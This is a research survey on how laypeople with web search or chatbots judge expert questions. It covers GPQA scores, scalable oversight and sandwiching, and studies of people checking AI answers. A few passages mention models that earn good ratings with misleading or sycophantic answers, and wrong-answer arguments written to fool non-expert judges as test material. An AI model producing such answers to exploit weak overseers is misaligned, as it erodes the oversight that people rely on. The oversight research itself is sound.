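# Non-experts with web search and tools judging expert-level questions

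## Lay judges, web search and how the gap to experts is measured

A lay judge is someone without training in the field of a question, even if they are skilled in other fields. A domain expert has advanced training or practice in that field. Lay judges often have to decide expert questions. A patient's daughter may need to judge whether a surgeon's plan is sound, or a tenant whether a lease clause would hold up in court, with a web browser and perhaps an hour to decide. Increasingly, the answer they are checking came from a chatbot.

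Researchers in medicine, law, education and computer science have measured how much that hour helps, and the result depends heavily on the question. A lay judge can confirm or refute some claims by finding and reading a source, such as the year a statute took effect or the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. These claims are called lookup-checkable. Search-resistant (or "Google-proof") questions are ones that skilled non-experts usually get wrong even with unrestricted use of the web. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, such people scored not far above guessing. Laypeople diagnosing medical vignettes (short written case descriptions) gained only a few percentage points from searching.

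### Why AI developers study lay judges

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the method as very effective when raters can tell good behaviour from bad. But if a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, they argue, no human could reliably say whether the code is safe to run or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The same problem arises with much simpler outputs, because a rater who cannot tell a correct answer about contract law from a fluent wrong one will reward both. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that unreliable feedback risks rewarding output that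 only looks good, such as misleading or sycophantic answers.

An obvious remedy is to hire experts, and AI labs are doing so. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. This is expensive, and an attorney is still a lay judge on a question about surgery. Hiring experts also stops working once a system knows more than the best-trained rater.

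Scalable oversight is the field that studies this last situation. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Jain and colleagues prefer the name "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest covering a very large number of outputs. The work is mostly experimental so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

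Many of the experiments follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. The non-experts represent humanity at a later date, when nobody will be able to grade the model's work. That is why AI researchers care how well laypeople with web access do on questions whose answers are already known.

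### Answering and checking

In experiments, lay judges do one of two tasks. They either answer the question unaided, using only search and without seeing a proposed answer, or check whether an answer supplied by another person or an AI is right.

Checking an answer is sometimes clearly easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 times 97 gives that number. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that using weaker judges to supervise stronger models rests on the assumption that identifying or criticising a correct answer is easier than producing it. A supplied answer gives a lay judge technical terms to search for and specific claims to look up. But many expert answers are harder to check than a factorisation. Checking a diagnosis properly means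 ruling out the other diagnoses, which is most of the work of making it.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Those who saw an AI's answer and then researched it online averaged 73% or 74%, depending on the group. Ten people who had only web search averaged 73%. The comparison shows no large advantage for checking an AI's answer over using web search alone. However, it cannot exclude a real difference in either direction, because the search-only group was small and its members' scores ranged from 50% to about 90%.

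The AI's answers in that experiment were right 75% of the time, so a participant who approved all of them without searching the web would have scored 75%, slightly above the average of those who did the research. In checking tasks generally, a checker's accuracy means little unless the reader knows how often the supplied answers were right. It is better to report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect supplied answers.

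Three terms describe what can go wrong in a checker's head:

- Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often that person is right, so that a well-calibrated judge is correct on about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence.
- Deference is accepting a supplied answer because of who or what gave it.
- Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

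Good calibration can make a lay judge with mediocre accuracy useful, since a person who knows which answers are shaky can take those to an expert. Deference is harder to assess. Deferring to a source that is usually right is often sensible, but it does harm when the source is wrong, which is when a check is needed. Experts defer too. In a small exercise in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed points on which their own ratings of AI-written reports differed from a model's. They switched to the model's view more often when the topic was near their specialty than when it was squarely inside it. The exercise used only ten questions from each setting, picked for high disagreement, but the difference is in the direction one would expect.

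### Access, time and tools

What a lay judge can do also depends on which sources they can open and how much time they have. Access may be limited to the free web or include paywalled journals, textbooks and legal databases. Time has varied widely between studies. The crowd workers whom Jain and colleagues recruited to fact-check AI-written sentences checked about 25 an hour in the first round, or under two and a half minutes each, whereas Recchia and colleagues asked for around twenty minutes of research per question. Both groups used the web, but the two results don't measure the same thing.

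Tools range from calculators and specialist software to AI assistants, and the form of the help matters as much as its presence. Jain and colleagues tested this on 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Working alone, people correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. When they saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, but not its verdict, their accuracy was 79.3% and 64.0%, though only the first gain was statistically significant. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they deferred to it. Their accuracy rose as high as 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong they did significantly worse than people working alone.

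Practice and motivation also belong on the list, though they are not quite resources in the same sense. In a later round of the same project, with a more practised pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The raters had not earned a degree in the meantime, so some of what a lay judge lacks is skill at checking, which can be learned.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turn these points into a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. A report that compares a model with people must state how much time the people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also say how the testers motivated them and how long they actually spent on a typical question. Bored or badly equipped participants can produce an artificially low human score, which makes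 the model look more dangerous than it is. In a study of lay judges, such participants can make web search look less useful than it is.

### Two measures

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across tests because guessing pays better on some than on others. As *FactoryBench* (2026) puts the problem, a score of 50% demonstrates nothing where guessing would give 50%, but it is above chance where guessing would give 25%. Chance-corrected accuracy rescales the score so that guessing comes out at 0 and a perfect record at 1:

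chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

In an invented example, a lay judge answers 100 four-option questions and gets 40 right. The guessing rate is 0.25, so the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. This can be read as if the judge knew 20 answers and guessed the other 80, getting 20 of those right by luck. On two-option questions, the judge would need 60 right answers out of 100 for the same score, and 40 right answers would give −0.20, which is worse than expected from random guessing.

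When the number of options varies between questions, the correction for guessing has to be applied to each question before averaging, as *MuseBench* (2026) does. *AusClinBench* (2026) sets the guessing rate at zero for free-text answers, which leaves the raw score unchanged.

The formula corrects for blind guessing, but people seldom guess blindly. Someone who can rule out one obviously wrong option in four and then guesses among the rest will average 33%, for a corrected score of 0.11, without knowing a single answer. The correction also misses participants who defer to an AI on every question. With two options and an AI that is right 75% of the time, a participant who always approves the AI's answer gets a corrected score of 0.50.

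The other measure asks how much of the distance to the experts a lay judge covers by searching:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy after search − accuracy before search) / (expert accuracy − accuracy before search)

Suppose laypeople score 40% before searching and 55% after, and experts score 80%. The share of the gap closed is (55 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 15/40, or 37.5%. Correcting the scores for guessing doesn't change this share if the guessing rate is the same for all three, because the correction subtracts the same amount from each score and divides by the same number, and both cancel. The share is negative if laypeople score lower after searching, and above 100% if they score higher than the experts.

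Burns and colleagues use a measure of the same form, "performance gap recovered", in experiments where the weak supervisor is a small AI model instead of a person. A larger model learns from the small model's imperfect labels, and the ceiling is the score the larger model reaches when it learns from correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

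The weakest part of the measure is the expert score in the denominator. Khan and colleagues had people choose between two answers to questions about a story they had not read. With no help they scored 60%. After following a debate between two AI models that had the text, each arguing for a different answer, they scored 88%. For the expert level, Khan and colleagues used a score of 89% from earlier work in which people could read the story. On those numbers the debate closed 28/29 of the gap, or 97%. But they had kept only questions that every untimed reader in the earlier work got right, so they expected 89% to be too low. If the true expert level is 100%, the same judge scores close only 28/40 of the gap, or 70%.

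### What a fair comparison needs

Experts need the same care as laypeople, and above all the same resources. If laypeople search while experts answer from memory, the result mixes the effect of training with the effect of search. In the invented example above, letting the experts search as well might raise their score from 80% to 90%, and the share of the gap that the laypeople close would drop from 37.5% to 30%. The experts' field also has to be clear. McCaslin and colleagues ask reports to state each group's specific field and its education or professional experience, because "expert" on its own can cover almost anyone with a doctorate.

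A comparison also needs a reliable answer key. People who write hard questions make mistakes, and specialists disagree about the answers. If one in ten answers on the key is wrong, a person who always finds the true answer will score 90%. Such errors lower experts' scores the most, because experts reach the true answer most often, so the gap looks narrower than it is. The usual safeguard is to have other experts answer each question without seeing the key. When they disagree with the key, someone has to read the reasoning, because the question may be flawed or the expert may have made a mistake.

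The measured gap also depends on which people and questions are selected. Bowman and colleagues assigned five participants to each of two tasks and excluded one from each task's results because that person had done far better without AI help than the other four (84% against 57% on specialised exam questions, 89% against 49% on timed reading comprehension). This is defensible in a sandwiching experiment, which requires people who lack the relevant knowledge or skill, but the remaining scores no longer describe what careful non-experts in general can do.

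Selecting questions has a stronger effect. If researchers discard every question that non-experts answer correctly, non-experts will do badly on the rest, however useful search is in general. Part of that low score is luck. Some questions stay in the set only because the people who tried them made a mistake, and a new group would do better. A set built this way is valuable for testing oversight, which requires questions that judges cannot settle on their own. Its score does not measure how often an hour of web search fails on the questions people ordinarily look up.

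## Graduate science questions written to defeat web search

The best-known set of search-resistant questions is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). David Rein released it in 2023 with seven co-authors, including Samuel Bowman, who had led the 2022 sandwiching experiments. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Most people know GPQA as a test for language models, but Rein's team also gave the questions to skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely and were paid well for right answers.

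*GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the language-model testing company Vals AI, includes a few worked examples in the same style. In one, a chemist leaving a synthetic organic chemistry lab complains that the compounds are "on top of each other", and the question is what this most likely means. The answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists often separate mixtures by chromatography, in which substances of different polarity travel different distances, and these compounds have travelled the same distance. One wrong option is a literal reading of the remark, that the compounds are bonding to each other.

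Another example looks much easier to search for. One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a fully recessive gene variant, and the question is what proportion of people carry the variant but are not expected to develop the disease. Someone who finds the Hardy–Weinberg equation can work it out, whereas the chemist's remark gives a searcher no such technical term to start from. If q is the frequency of the variant, then q² = 1/400 and q = 1/20, so the share of carriers is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400.

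### How the authors tested each question

A specialist wrote each question and an explanation of the correct answer. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer the question and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it. A third specialist answered the revised version. The second and third specialists are the "expert validators". Three non-experts also tried each question.

According to From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, the non-experts were PhD candidates in other fields, so a physicist might get a question on genetics. They spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average, though the budgeted time was closer to 20. They did so partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. An expert validation took roughly 15 minutes, less than half as long.

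All this cost about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and each question needed around two hours of paid work, half for writing and expert checking and half for the three non-experts. Finding people was also difficult, because those with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs and little need for extra income.

### What the scores mean

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, give the non-experts' accuracy as 34% and the experts' as 65%, or 74% after an adjustment. With four options the guessing rate is 25%, so correcting for guessing lowers all three figures:

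| Group | Raw accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with the web | 34% | (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12 |
| Experts | 65% | (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.53 |
| Experts, with admitted slips counted as correct | 74% | (0.74 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.65 |

The non-experts did about as well as someone who knew 12 answers in 100 and guessed the rest.

GPQA adjusts expert accuracy from 65% to 74% by discounting some of the experts' own mistakes. Experts chose a different answer from the question's writer 35% of the time, and GPQA reports that in a quarter of these cases the expert's response acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. A quarter of 35% is 8.75%, and adding that to 65% gives just under 74%. Zollicoffer and colleagues misread the adjustment as leaving out questions that the experts had found to be flawed, but it concerns the experts' errors on questions that were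 probably fine.

The 74% is therefore best read as an estimate of how many questions have an answer that specialists can agree on. It overstates what experts can do, because it counts questions they got wrong as correct, and nobody adjusted the non-experts' score in the same way. The fair comparison is between the non-experts' 34% and the experts' 65%.

Even this comparison probably understates the gap. If only 74% of the questions have a sound answer, and the experts matched the key only on those questions, they got 88% of the sound questions right (65/74). That is an upper limit, since experts will sometimes have matched a faulty key by luck.

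Measuring how much the web helped would require the non-experts' score without it. If they would have scored 25% by guessing, the web closed 9 points of the 40-point gap between them and the experts, or 22.5%. The share is smaller if they already knew enough to beat guessing. It is larger if the wrong options were tempting enough to pull their unaided score below 25%, which is possible on questions like the one about the chemist.

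### Selection and the Diamond subset

The 34% is low partly because GPQA's writers were trying to produce questions that outsiders would miss. They considered a question a failure if a quick search would settle it.

The effect is stronger in GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions on which AI companies usually report scores. A question qualified if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. According to Vals AI, the subset also excludes any question that more than one of its three non-experts answered correctly. That rule caps the non-experts' average on Diamond at one in three, however good they are.

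A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a score. Suppose three non-experts each have an even chance of getting any question right. Out of every eight questions, on average, one will be missed by all three people and three will be answered correctly by exactly one person. Those four questions stay in the set and the other four are removed. The three people gave 12 answers to the remaining questions, of which 3 were right, so their recorded score is 25%, which makes them look as if they were guessing even though they can answer half of all the questions. Three new people of the same ability would average 50% on the same four questions.

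GPQA's non-experts were far less accurate than that, but the filter lowers the scores of weaker groups too. Pure guessers would average 25% on any new set of questions, but they score about 17% on the questions that pass the filter.

The human scores for the full collection are often mistakenly reported as scores for Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an online leaderboard for AI models, for example, gives 34% for non-experts and 65% for PhD experts on the 198 questions. The 34% is above the one-in-three cap, and the 65% was measured before most of the questions that experts missed were removed.

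The way the Diamond questions were selected raised the original expert validators' scores, just as it lowered the non-experts' scores. A question was included only if at least one of its two expert validators had answered it correctly. Experts, however, have been retested. In 2024 OpenAI recruited a new group of people with PhDs to answer Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to a Nature news article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Corrected for guessing, that is about 0.60.

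OpenAI's announcement omitted how many experts took part, how long they had and whether they could search the web. Still, the new group's score is a better guide to how experts do on Diamond than the validators' record, because nobody used the new group's answers to choose the questions. In an equivalent retest, a fresh group of non-experts with web access would probably do somewhat better on Diamond than the first group did.

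### Errors in the answer key

Experts disagreed with the question writers 35% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions collected for GPQA could be flawed. Excluding the cases where experts admitted a mistake lowers that limit to about 26%. Many of the remaining disagreements are probably expert mistakes too, since even specialists in the same subfield know different things.

Diamond should have far fewer flawed questions. If a question is so flawed that experts can only guess, one expert will match the answer key one time in four, and two will both match it one time in 16. Requiring two matches should remove most of these questions. It won't remove those with a predictable error, where the experts make the same mistake as the writer or infer what the writer meant.

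A physics question about Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state, shows how this happens. The second expert validator pointed out that the question assigned the operators to the state, when they belong to the process acting on it. The wording stayed because questions could be revised only once, after the first expert's check. One of the formulas was also wrong. The first expert still agreed with the writer's answer, and another physicist who looked at the question after its release could tell which option was right because any valid set of Kraus operators must satisfy certain general conditions. A lay judge who found the correct formula online would see that it didn't match the one in the question but couldn't tell whether that mattered.

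Two later reviews found few suspect questions in Diamond. For one of them, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues hired 20 specialists, 17 with a PhD in a relevant field, to review all 198 questions. The team marked seven (3.5%) as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the original writers. For several of the seven, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt.

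*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions (3.6%) without using human specialists. It applied item response theory, a statistical method for inferring what each test question measures from who gets it right, to the answers of many AI models. On the flagged questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same option, which the key marks as wrong. The key may be wrong, or the option may be a well-made trap that only a model with some knowledge of the subject falls into. The audit treated the key as correct throughout, on the grounds that non-experts cannot reliably settle such questions.

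### What current AI models change

Zollicoffer and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the o1 model scored 77.3%, making it the first to beat the recruited PhDs. By September 1, 2026, the top score on Vals AI's list was 95.45%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

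Differences of a point or two between these models mean very little. When Epoch AI ran a single model on Diamond with different prompts and settings, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and with only 198 questions even that spread was not statistically significant. The models may also have little room left to improve. If the key is wrong on all seven questions that Recchia and colleagues marked as unreliable, someone who always gives the true answer will score 191 out of 198, or 96.5%, and a model would have to match some of the key's wrong answers to score well above that.

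A lay judge can benefit from a cheaper, faster model than the best available. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.44% in Vals AI's tests and took about 20 seconds per question. The PhD candidates spent more than 35 minutes per question and scored 34% on a set that had not yet been filtered based on their answers.

A lay judge who has the web but no chatbot is in the same position as in 2023. With a chatbot, the judge can now get an answer that is nearly always right, but has no good way to find the exceptions. Suppose a chatbot gets 188 Diamond questions right and 10 wrong, and a lay judge reviews all its answers, spotting 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejecting 20% of the right ones. The judge would reject 8 wrong answers and about 38 right ones, so more than four in five of the rejections would be mistakes. Crowd workers' record at fact-checking AI-written sentences suggests that 80% accuracy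 is optimistic for both right and wrong answers. A judge who accepted every answer without checking would score 95%, well above OpenAI's PhDs.

Sources also disagree about what models are doing when they answer these questions. Vals AI describes the questions as needing deep understanding and reasoning, not recall or search. From the New World instead argues that high scores show a model retrieving information better than a search engine can. A lay judge may be able to find a page that confirms a retrieved fact, but has to follow the model's working if it reasoned its way to the answer.

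In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues prepared material for studying judges in that second position. They produced a step-by-step argument for a wrong answer to each Diamond question. GPT-4 drafted the arguments, and specialists revised 165 of the 198. The specialists were told to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to look up formulas and definitions online and a calculator to check the arithmetic. This was an aim rather than a measured result, but it usefully describes what an untrustworthy chatbot's answer might look like.

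GPQA has also become less suitable for sandwiching, because the best models now outscore both the experts and the lay judges on its Diamond subset. Researchers can still use the questions by choosing an older model or by having a strong model argue for wrong answers.

### Novices with the web and with chatbots

GPQA tested people with the web and, separately, models on their own. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people who had both the web and models. Most of the team came from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and it included Julian Michael, who also co-wrote GPQA. They gave eight sets of hard biology questions and tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some participants could use only the web, with AI-written search results switched off. Others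 could also use several leading chatbots of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ten participants, most with backgrounds outside science, such as English, film or psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between web-only and chatbot conditions. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one task each in a single condition.

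After statistical adjustment, novices with only the web were correct about 5% of the time, and novices with chatbots about 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the chatbot group as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The chatbot group's accuracy was a little over three times as high.

Much of the gap between this 5% and the 34% on GPQA comes from the format. On several of the sets, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list and got no credit for a partly correct selection. In the versions given to experts and models, these lists had between 4 and 10 statements. Guessing true or false for each statement gives a perfect selection one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. It is therefore fairer to compare the 5% with the 0.12 that GPQA's non-experts scored after correction for guessing.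 The remaining difference is in the expected direction, since the ten novices were not PhD candidates and earned $28 an hour with no bonus for right answers.

Experts found the questions hard too. Zhang and colleagues report that experts who could use the web, but not chatbots or colleagues, scored 22.2%, 31.0% and 32.5% on three of these sets. Novices scored 5.1% with the web and 27.7% with chatbots on the first set, and 10.4% and 41.3% on the second. Chatbots therefore closed 132% of the gap between the novices' web-only score and the experts' score on the first set, and 150% on the second. On the third set, novices with chatbots scored 25.3%, below the experts. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. With equal time, the experts might have stayed ahead on the first set, where the difference was small.

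The chatbots often did better without the novices. On the third set, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of people using chatbots. The clearest exception was a set of 18 questions from a public test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which people with chatbots scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence that the people added anything, because some participants had come across questions from that test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using it early.

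Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. At full confidence, those with only the web averaged about 35% accuracy and those with chatbots about 45%, so both groups were badly overconfident. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since 35% is far above the overall web-only rate of 5%, though some of that difference may arise because people felt surer on the easier tasks. But someone who planned to consult an expert only when in doubt would have kept many wrong answers.

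Ten people supplied all the answers to the written questions, so one unusually good or poor searcher could noticeably shift the averages. The advantage of chatbots over the web is large enough that it would remain, but the exact percentages might change with different people.

### Whether more time helps

One objection to GPQA's 34% is that 35 minutes is not long, since a person who needed the answer might spend a whole day on it.

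Zhang and colleagues' data are better than GPQA's for judging whether more time would have helped. Their participants had up to an hour and a half per question on four of the sets, between four and six hours on three others, and 13 hours on the longest task. Every 30 minutes they recorded their best current answer and their confidence in it. With chatbots, scores rose over time on most of the sets. With only the web, scores stayed largely flat, so participants had found most of their correct answers early on. Not everyone used the full time, because participants could stop if they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. All-or-nothing marking may also have hidden some partial progress. Even so, there is little sign that a second and third hour on the web would have helped GPQA's non-experts much.

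In the longest task, unlike the others, the researchers gave every participant the main published paper on the problem and time to read it. People with only the web scored 58.2% and people with chatbots 53.4%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that supplying the paper changed the task from finding literature to interpreting it. If so, these novices could do a fair amount with a technical source once somebody had picked it out for them. However, they were from the group with scientific or technical training, and they earned credit for each part of the task, so the 58.2% is not comparable with the 5%.

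Long searches can also fail on questions that need no expertise. BrowseComp, a test for AI systems that browse the web, has 1,266 questions with short factual answers. According to *LakeQA* (2026), the question writers started with a fact and added conditions until only that fact met all of them. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, they made the question harder. The answers are very hard to find, but anyone who already has a candidate answer can easily check it by looking it up.

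People do poorly on such questions even with hours to spend. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which describes a newer test in the same style, screened professional annotators with ten BrowseComp questions. Candidates had to search for at least two hours before giving up on a question, and they needed only two correct answers to pass.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean version, includes a small trial in which native Korean speakers attempted 60 questions using ordinary search engines, with a limit of 30 minutes per question. They got 9 right and 7 wrong, and left 44 unanswered after using the full time on each. They knew they had failed on those 44, since someone looking for a particular name or date can usually tell when they haven't found it. The novices in the biology study, by contrast, were often certain of wrong answers.

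## Checking an AI's answer with twenty minutes of research

GPQA's non-experts had to choose among four options with no hint about which was right. Someone checking a chatbot's answer starts with that answer and an argument for it, which ought to make the research easier. Recchia and colleagues tested this in the second and main experiment of *Confirmation bias*. They hired 106 UK freelancers who had already completed a short version of the task conscientiously, and gave them all the same 48 two-option questions to work through over several weeks.

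The researchers used 12 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The law questions came from a bar exam preparation book and the surgery questions from a textbook of cases. The researchers cut each of these down to a right and a wrong option, then added irrelevant details and changed the wording so that pasting the question into Google would not bring up the original. Specialists checked that each question still had one clear answer. One expert wrote new questions for Lojban, and another validated them.

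For each question, participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then saw GPT-4's answer, with its step-by-step reasoning, and moved the slider again. Next they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and avoiding chatbots, and set the slider a third time. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, nine in each field. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

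### A question about crying at a funeral

One of the Lojban questions asks which of two sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two sentences are identical except that one contains *klaku* and the other *krixa*. GPT-4 went through the sentence phrase by phrase, translated *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream", and chose the sentence with *klaku*.

The choice depends entirely on the meaning of those two words, so it can be checked by looking them up. One person's screen recording shows a search for "lojban klaku krixa", with an online Lojban dictionary as the first result. The dictionary defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. This supports GPT-4's answer, although a hurried reader could see the word "cries" in the definition and draw the opposite conclusion. The searcher opened the dictionary and continued for another 220 logged steps of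 navigating and reading.

GPT-4's research questions for this item were of mixed value. It gave high priority to looking up the two words and medium priority to checking the Lojban for "At the funeral, I" and "can only". Both options contain those phrases, so checking them would confirm several statements in the AI's answer without helping to show whether its conclusion is correct.

### Similar averages, different spreads

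All the groups had almost the same average score. Participants who saw only GPT-4's answer averaged 74%. Those who also saw the research questions averaged 73%, as did the ten people who searched without any AI answer. Search seems to have helped those ten a lot, since unaided participants in these experiments started only slightly above 50%. Corrected for guessing, 73% on two-option questions is 0.46, compared with 0.12 for GPQA's non-experts. The questions were probably easier to research than GPQA's, since they came from exam preparation books, which cover established rules and standard practice, and nobody had removed the ones that non-experts could answer.

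The groups had similar averages, but the spread of individual scores differed widely. The standard deviation was 4 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's answer, 6 among those who also saw the research questions, and 12 among those who saw neither. Two of the ten unaided searchers got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right (90% and 88%), better than all 106 people in the main experiment. Two others got 50% and 58%, worse than 98% of those 106.

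If seeing the AI's answer made no difference, the chance that the two best of 116 people would both be in the group of ten is 10/116 × 9/115, or about 0.7%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4's answers moved people's scores towards GPT-4's, which helped weak searchers and held back strong ones. However, the researchers added the group of ten separately and did not assign people to it at random, so its members may have differed in other ways. The group's average score is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 82%.

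A searcher's answer is a more useful check on the AI's if the searcher hasn't seen the AI's answer, even if seeing it wouldn't change the searcher's accuracy. Suppose an unaided searcher is right 73% of the time and the AI 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On two-option questions they will agree about 62% of the time, and when they agree they will be right 89% of the time. The other 38% of questions can go to an expert. In practice, both will tend to fail on the same hard questions, so agreement will be less reliable than this. It will be even less reliable if the searcher has read the AI's answer first, because the searcher will sometimes agree out of deference.

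### Why the research questions did not help

The AI-written research questions did not improve accuracy. Among the first 67 participants, those who had the questions were slightly less accurate than those who didn't (72% against 74%). Among the other 39, who also earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop early or go beyond 20 minutes, the questions made no significant difference to accuracy.

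Recchia and colleagues suggest that the research questions may have distracted people from their own lines of enquiry, and that many were poor. They asked specialists to review the 72 research questions for the 12 items that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. The specialists thought 28 were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, including 10 of the 18 in surgery but only 4 of the 18 in Lojban. Twenty minutes may also be too short for such specialised subjects, though few of the people who were free to take longer did so.

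### Growing confidence in wrong answers

After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, even when those answers were wrong. This was also true of participants who earned a bonus for accuracy. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help people tell them apart to some extent.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the AI's answer, even if the conclusion didn't depend on it. The funeral question is an example of how easily that could happen. The instructions may have made it worse at first by telling people who finished early to spend the remaining time verifying claims in the AI's answer. The researchers dropped this instruction for the last 39 participants, but those participants still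 became more confident in wrong answers.

Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4 learned largely from the kind of text people find online, so where it is wrong, the pages easiest to find may be misleading too. If they are, even an unbiased reader would become more confident in the wrong answer. A larger unaided group would help separate the two explanations by showing how often people choose GPT-4's wrong answers without having seen them.

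The experiment has other limits. It used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. A current model would make fewer mistakes on these questions, and those mistakes would probably be harder to spot. Some participants were also not lay judges on every question. Of the 116 people, including the ten who worked unaided, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and 10 in law. Recchia and colleagues also caution that they tested only simple forms of help and can conclude little about more elaborate methods, such as multi-round debates between AI models.

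### The deference threshold

Participants scored slightly below GPT-4 although they caught some of its mistakes. How good a checker has to be before checking beats accepting everything can be worked out with a little algebra. Let p be the probability that the assistant is right, c the share of its wrong answers that the checker corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the checker wrongly overturns. Then:

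accuracy with checking = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

Accepting every answer gives an accuracy of p. Checking does better when (1 − p)c is greater than pw, or:

c > p/(1 − p) × w

The deference threshold is how well a person must check an assistant's answers to do better than accepting them all. When the assistant is right 75% of the time, it gives three right answers for every wrong one, so the share of its errors the person catches must be more than three times the share of its right answers they overturn. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as large.

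Suppose a checker catches 40% of the errors and overturns 15% of the right answers. These are invented figures, but they give a result close to the one in the experiment. With an assistant that is right 75% of the time, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.40, or about 74%. The checker would have needed to catch more than 45% of the errors to improve on the assistant. The same checker does increasing damage as the assistant gets better:

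| Assistant's accuracy | Errors caught must exceed | Accuracy after this checker's work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × right answers overturned | 62.5% | +12.5 points |
| 75% | 3 × | 73.8% | −1.2 points |
| 90% | 9 × | 80.5% | −9.5 points |
| 95% | 19 × | 82.8% | −12.2 points |
| 99% | 99 × | 84.6% | −14.4 points |

If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a checker who overturns more than about 5% of its right answers will do worse than someone who accepts every answer, even if the checker catches every error. Checking is harder still when questions have more than two options, because a checker who correctly rejects an answer must then find the right one.

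Recchia and colleagues' first experiment gives real values for both rates. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model, without web access. GPT-3.5's initial answer was right on three of the four questions. On the one it got wrong, 72 people (37.5%) reached the right answer. Participants' overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they failed to accept about 18% of GPT-3.5's right answers. At that rate, they would have had to correct about 54% of its errors to match the 75% it scored alone.

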